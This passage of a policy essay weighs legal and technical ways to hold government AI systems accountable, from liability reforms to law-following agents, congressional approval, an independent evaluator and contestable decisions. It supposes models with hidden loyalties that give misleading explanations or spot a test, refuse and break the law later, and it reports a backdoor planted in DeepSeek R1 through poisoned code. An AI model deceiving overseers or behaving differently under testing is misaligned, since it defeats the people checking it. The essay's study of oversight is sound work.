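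Companies may still have a reason to let outsiders inspect their systems. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that a lab worried about pressure from the executive branch would benefit from regular independent audits, because it could truthfully tell an official that someone would find any hidden loyalty he asked for. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company executive who doesn't want to offend the White House a similar excuse, that the company's lawyers and insurers won't allow it. An agency that writes its own software has no outside company to make either excuse, and its programmers answer to the official who wants the loyalty. If builder liability pushed governments to build software in-house, it could remove one more group of people who might refuse.

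What the software replaces also matters, because people have hidden loyalties too and can keep them secret for a long time. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen both worked for organisations whose job includes catching spies. Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two lie detector tests during that time. Hanssen, who worked for the FBI, spied on and off for more than two decades.

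Masley argues that computers are easier to hold accountable because they operate under what amounts to totalitarian surveillance, and for ordinary corruption the argument is strong. A state that suspects favouritism can rerun a model's decisions with the care home owners' names changed, which it can't do with human inspectors.

In reply to Masley, a reader objected that an AI system's explanation of its decision may be a plausible story unconnected to the computation behind it, and that engineers can't point to a line of code instead. A hidden loyalty makes this worse, because the system may have learned to give a misleading explanation. Masley's main example is a self-driving Waymo car that ran over a cat in San Francisco, where everyone could see the harm and whose car it was. A missed factory inspection is harder to notice, because the factory looks like any other.

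The larger problem is that the model's owner controls the monitoring of it. An agency can search its model for a loyalty to the builder, and a builder can search for a loyalty to a foreign state. But when the model is loyal to the head of the agency, he decides whether anyone looks at the logs and can have the model replaced before anyone does. If a human inspector takes bribes, a colleague may notice and can report him without needing access that the agency head controls.

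## Which legal or technical changes would narrow the gap?

Legislators can narrow the accountability gap by giving officials less protection, by giving builders more protection, or by making the agency pay no matter who was at fault. Other proposals leave liability unchanged and try to replace what automation removes, such as a subordinate who can refuse an illegal order. Each could change how much officials want to automate, how willing builders are to supply the software, and how likely anyone is to catch a hidden loyalty in it.

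### Two states without qualified immunity

In 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, Colorado let people sue police officers for violating their rights under the state constitution and barred qualified immunity as a defence. According to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *SB20-217*, the employer pays the whole judgment unless it decides that the officer had no good-faith, reasonable belief that he was acting lawfully, in which case the officer owes 5% of the judgment or $25,000, whichever is less. The same rule applies to settlements, according to the text in Justia's *2020 Colorado Revised Statutes* (2020). On a $200,000 settlement like the one Randal Reid received in Louisiana for a false face match, an officer would pay at most $10,000. The law covers only peace officers, so caseworkers keep their immunity.

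New Mexico's Civil Rights Act, in force since July 2021, also removes qualified immunity, but people can sue only the public body, not its employees. Innocence Project's *Qualified Immunity in New Mexico* puts the original limit on damages at $2 million, and adjustments for inflation have since raised it to $2.5 million. The act applies to state agencies as well as police, so if New Mexico's benefits software cut off a disabled woman without a hearing, she could sue the agency for damages in state court. She would still struggle to show a constitutional violation if a caseworker had merely misread her form.

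Alex Reinert, Joanna Schwartz and James Pfander studied both reforms in *Watching the Sky Not Fall*, whose abstract the law professor Robinette reproduces. They requested records from police agencies in Colorado and New Mexico and, for comparison, in Utah and Washington. They found no significant increase in lawsuits, payouts, insurance premiums or staff turnover, though they call the study preliminary.

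Other figures from New Mexico look worse. Albuquerque Journal's *Steady rise in state civil rights claims draws lawmakers' attention* reports that the state's payouts for civil rights claims rose from $6.3 million in the 2022 budget year to nearly $33.4 million three years later. Claims had already risen from 331 in 2019 to 530 in 2021, before the law took effect, and numbered 531 in 2024 and 629 in 2025. The cost per claim therefore seems to have grown much more than the number of claims. But these figures cover prisons and other agencies as well as police, and they include federal claims. Without a comparison state, nobody can tell how much of the increase the act caused.

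The main objection is that officers will quit or avoid risky work. Averett (2023) argues in *An Unqualified Defense of Qualified Immunity* that legislatures should strengthen the immunity because violent crime was rising and police staffing was collapsing. The turnover data are good evidence against this objection, at least for reforms in which employers still pay nearly everything.

Those reforms probably don't change how much officials want to automate, since their own money was never much at risk, but they could make software's failures easier to expose. A judge who can't dismiss a case because the technology is new has to decide whether the agency broke the law, and later victims can cite that ruling.

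### Sending the bill to the agency

If an agency had to pay for every wrongful decision, by staff or by software, it would have a reason to choose whichever does less harm. In the earlier invented example, the caseworkers' errors cost people $40 million and the software's cost $20 million. With a 30% chance of having to pay, the agency would expect to pay $12 million for the caseworkers and $6 million for the software, so it would automate. When only the builder was liable, the same 30% chance led the builder to refuse the contract.

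The agency may be more likely to pay for the software's errors, though, because one faulty rule is easier to prove than 200 caseworkers' separate mistakes. If the agency had only a 10% chance of paying for its caseworkers' errors, the caseworkers would cost it $4 million, and it would keep them even though they do twice as much harm as the software. A fixed payment for each wrongly stopped benefit, with no need to prove fault, would treat caseworkers and software more equally.

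Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, argues that agencies need enforceable accountability for vendors' AI as well as their own. Holding them accountable for both would end the legal advantage that state agencies now have when they write their own software. For federal agencies, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could let people sue the United States when an AI agent without legal constraints harms them, and remove the immunities that block similar suits over human agents.

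Taxpayers would fund these payments, and counties in New Mexico already complain about the cost. Bates reports in *Counties raise alarm over Civil Rights Act costs; lawyers defend it* that their contributions to the insurance pool for police claims rose from $16.6 million in 2020 to $34.4 million in 2026. Grace Philips, who manages the pool, says this money could have paid for training, roads or hospitals. Maria Martinez Sanchez of the ACLU replies that agencies should stop violating people's rights. She has the better argument on principle, because the harm costs someone money whether or not the agency pays. Civil rights lawyers also dispute the pool's figures, and one points out that deaths at the Albuquerque jail rose over the same period.

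A more serious problem is that officials may have left their jobs by the time the agency pays. Insurance partly solves this, because a county's contributions can rise while the people who made the mistake are still there. But agency liability may not last. State senator George Muñoz has proposed lowering New Mexico's cap and restoring immunity for public bodies that believed in good faith that they were acting lawfully. An agency could then defend a bad system by saying it had trusted the vendor.

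### Liability that builders can't sign away

Liability caps and indemnities in a builder's contract can leave the agency to bear losses that the builder caused. The AI LEAD Act, the Senate bill that would treat AI systems as products, would make some of these terms unenforceable. The EU's new directive does the same for terms that limit an injured person's claim.

In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm caused by their agents (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The draft is relevant to a person whose benefits stop, because she is a third party to the state's software contract. But a right to sue would help her little if courts still refuse claims for purely financial loss. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest extending negligence law to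 such losses when an AI agent acts unlawfully. For benefits systems, that extension would probably matter more than a ban on waivers.

Opponents of stricter liability can point to DuPont's refusal to supply implant makers. A general-purpose AI company could similarly refuse to supply government agencies. Specialist government vendors have shown little sign of leaving, but they have also paid very little in liability claims. Much stricter liability might make them leave, and agencies could respond by writing more software themselves.

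Congress is considering several approaches but has settled on none. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft would also override state AI laws and would impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its wording, a law that overrides state AI laws could remove rules that help victims, such as California's AB 316. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, including one that requires outside audits of advanced AI developers, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

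### Protection for builders who meet a standard

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a stated standard. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, includes a limited one. The state's attorney general can't win a case against a company that found its own violation through testing or that substantially follows a recognised framework such as NIST's. The law gives private citizens no right to sue, so the safe harbour protects the company only from the state. In the US Senate, the RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, used their AI, if the developers published technical documentation. Most caseworkers are not licensed professionals, so the bill would give developers of benefits software little protection.

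A good safe harbour could fix a weakness in the contractor defence, which gives builders little reason to look for dangers they don't know about. If protection depended on testing for bias and keeping training records, builders would do both. But a company that has met the standard has less reason to do more, and a well-hidden loyalty might still pass the tests. Legislators can exclude fraud and deliberate wrongdoing, as the SAFETY Act does, though a victim would have to prove them. Victims of honest mistakes would get nothing unless the agency paid. A safe harbour is therefore much easier to defend if the agency is also liable.

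### AI agents that refuse

An AI agent can't be imprisoned for following an illegal order, so replacing officials with agents removes a check on their leaders. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to replace that check with law-following AI, meaning agents that serve their users but refuse to act illegally for them.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties on AI agents directly, as it does on corporations. It could then require people to build and use only agents that meet those duties. For example, a developer might have to take reasonable care that its agent follows the law, and anyone who deployed an agent that broke the law could be strictly liable. They don't think lawsuits are enough for the most sensitive government jobs, because illegal behaviour may be hard to detect and immunity blocks many claims. For those jobs, they would make an agent pass a test of its willingness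 to follow the law before the government could deploy it. Judges could also set aside regulations issued by agents that aren't constrained to follow the law.

Suppose a governor orders an agent to stop paying benefits to everyone who signed a petition against him. A law-following agent would refuse. But it would probably carry out the order in the earlier factory example, because that order looked like ordinary policy. An agent with a hidden loyalty might also recognise the governor's order as a test, refuse it, and break the law later.

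O'Keefe and colleagues say they haven't settled which laws an agent must follow. Obeying the Constitution matters much more than not jaywalking, and a duty to follow every law could be unworkable. They also think an agent should sometimes be able to do things that may be illegal, partly because the law is often unclear and partly because legal systems need some disobedience to change.

Deciding how an agent should interpret the law is harder still. An agent that relied on its own reading might reach eccentric conclusions. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but courts never consider many of the rules that bind the executive. The agent would also have to disregard favorable outcomes obtained improperly, such as by bribing a judge or persuading the president to grant a pardon.

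The president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. AI agents that had to accept them would be a weak check on a president who wanted something illegal, but letting agents reject them would mean software could overrule an elected leader. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether agents should have to accept them. They also worry that a single trial judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every government agent at once, and they suggest sending such disputes to randomly chosen panels of judges.

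Finally, testing could slow the government's adoption of useful AI. O'Keefe and colleagues are optimistic that legislators can find a way to avoid this, but say this work still has to be done.

### Using Congress's control of money

Congress could enforce such a requirement by refusing to fund agents that haven't passed. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that Congress decides when and on what terms public money becomes available. Congress could, for instance, forbid spending on AI agents in criminal prosecutions until the agents met a published standard.

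This depends on the executive respecting the limit. *Appropriations Presidentialism* (Lawrence, Pasachoff and Price, 2025) describes the second Trump administration's claim that it can condition, delay or cancel spending on its own authority. Courts have often stayed out of spending disputes, although *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) reports that lower courts have begun to intervene. Refusing to spend money that Congress has provided is different from spending it on something Congress has forbidden, so a ban might survive even if the president won some of the current disputes. The Antideficiency Act already makes it a crime for federal employees to knowingly spend more than Congress has allowed, but prosecutors, who work for the president, have apparently never brought a case under it.

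*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes a stronger control because even law-following agents could exploit loopholes. Congress would ban advanced AI by default from the government functions most open to abuse, which might include prosecutions, criminal investigations and domestic military deployments. To use a particular system, the president could submit a proposal describing its test results, safeguards and authorised users, and Congress would vote on it. Agencies could develop and test prototypes without a vote. They would get a generous budget to attract vendors, who might otherwise worry that Congress would reject the finished product. Employees who wilfully broke the ban, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

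O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. If one AI system can do the work of a whole department, its design matters at least as much as who leads the department.

The obvious objection is that a gridlocked Congress, which hasn't brought AI bills to a vote, may not be able to review AI systems one by one, and useful ones could wait for years. O'Keefe accepts that this concern is reasonable, but answers that automating the executive without more congressional oversight would be disastrous. He also notes that early Congresses controlled spending down to soldiers' daily rations. His reply is more convincing for prosecutions than it would be for benefits, where delay also hurts people. A Congress controlled by the president's allies is a harder case, because it might approve whatever he asked for.

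### An evaluator outside the executive

The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to create a team of model testers that doesn't answer to the president. The team could be a new body or part of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. It would have legal authority to test both the models that agencies use and the commercial versions, and would check them for loyalty to anyone in the executive branch. It would report to Congress and publish its results where possible. O'Keefe proposes a similar office to advise Congress on the systems it has to approve.

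Of these proposals, this one most directly targets a loyalty that senior officials want. It could still fail for lack of access, just as one team failed in the 2025 auditing exercise because it could only ask the model questions. A law that gave the GAO only that level of access would accomplish little.

The GAO probably couldn't block a system either. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't give executive powers to the GAO's head, because Congress can remove him. The GAO could report that a model favoured the president's donors, but someone else would have to stop the agency from using it. O'Keefe's approval vote would give Congress a way to act on such a report.

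An evaluator might also misuse its access. The foundation acknowledges that an institution able to check a model can also influence how it behaves, and Congress has political interests of its own. O'Keefe would divide his proposed office into majority and minority staff so that each party had experts it trusted. Independent researchers could start evaluating models sooner, because congressional staff mostly use commercial models that outsiders can already test.

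Testing would work better if builders kept good records. *AI Integrity* recommends logs that nobody can secretly alter and records of where training data came from. These could help investigators work out whether a model has a planted loyalty and who planted it. They could also help detect tampering by outsiders. According to the report, a security researcher created a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by putting malicious text in public code that the model was trained on. The report also suggests having private security companies try to poison leading models to show how often existing defences fail. It argues that market incentives alone are unlikely to produce enough of this work.

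### Decisions that people can challenge

Most people harmed by a decision system need to know what happened and how to object. In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) use the term "contestability" for the ability to challenge a decision effectively. Their recommendations came from a workshop of officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates.

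An agency would tell the public before it decided to automate, and would tell each affected person that software had played a part in her case. The notice would explain the decision well enough for her to know what she must prove. Her appeal could include anything relevant under the law, even if the software didn't use it. For example, if a law pays for care that is a "medical necessity", she could present other evidence that she needs the care. The agency would also plan in advance how to stop using a system that people can't adequately challenge.

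Michigan's MiDAS would have failed on nearly every point. Landau and colleagues also suggest watching for a high rate of challenges as a sign of a flawed system, but that might have missed the problem with MiDAS, because tens of thousands of the people it wrongly accused never appealed. Agencies would also need to check a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

Reproducibility is the most useful recommendation for finding hidden loyalties. It requires an agency to keep records and old model versions so that the same inputs produce the same decision when someone challenges it. An auditor could then rerun the care home files with the owners' names changed, even after the builder had released a new model. Contestability helps much less in discovering the favouritism, because a chain that escapes inspection won't complain and its residents receive no decision they could appeal.

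Landau and colleagues would also use government contracts to require that automated decisions be open to challenge, and would stop contractors from using trade secrets to obstruct a challenge. If Houston's schools had bought their scoring software on those terms, the teachers could have examined it properly. Vendors may object that competitors will copy their work, or that fraudsters will learn how to avoid detection. A judge can limit who sees the details, which addresses most of the first objection and some of the second.

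Enforcement is less certain, because the woman who needs the information is not a party to the contract, and an agency embarrassed by its software may not insist on disclosure. Legislators could solve this by giving affected people their own right to the information. Landau and colleagues wanted binding federal standards that built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. They also recommended that federal officials require states that run federally funded programmes to make automated decisions contestable. This requirement would cover many benefits systems.

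### The proposals compared

Nobody has measured how these changes would affect automation, so the comparison rests mostly on the incentives each would create.

| Proposal | Officials' wish to automate | Builders' willingness to supply | Chance of catching a hidden loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| End qualified immunity, with employers still paying | Little change | Little change | Slightly higher, as more cases reach a ruling |
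| Make the agency pay | Higher for software that outperforms staff, lower for software that doesn't | Higher if the agency pays instead of the builder | Higher, unless the agency's head is the beneficiary |
| Builder liability that contracts can't waive | Little change, but perhaps more in-house software | Lower, especially for general-purpose AI companies | Higher, through evidence that courts order builders to disclose |
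| Safe harbour for builders | Little change | Higher | Higher if the standard requires good audits, otherwise lower |
| Law-following AI, with proof before use | Lower among officials who want unquestioning obedience | Somewhat lower, because of testing costs | Higher for plainly illegal orders, little change for favours that look lawful |
| Congressional approval | Lower for the restricted uses | Mixed: paid prototypes, but a risk of rejection | Higher if Congress has its own experts |
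| Evaluator outside the executive | Lower among officials who want a secretly loyal system | Slightly lower, because of the access required | Much higher, if it can examine weights and training data |
| Contestability and limits on trade secrets | Somewhat lower, because notices and appeals cost money | Lower among vendors that depend on secrecy | Higher where people suffer visible harm, lower for hidden favours |
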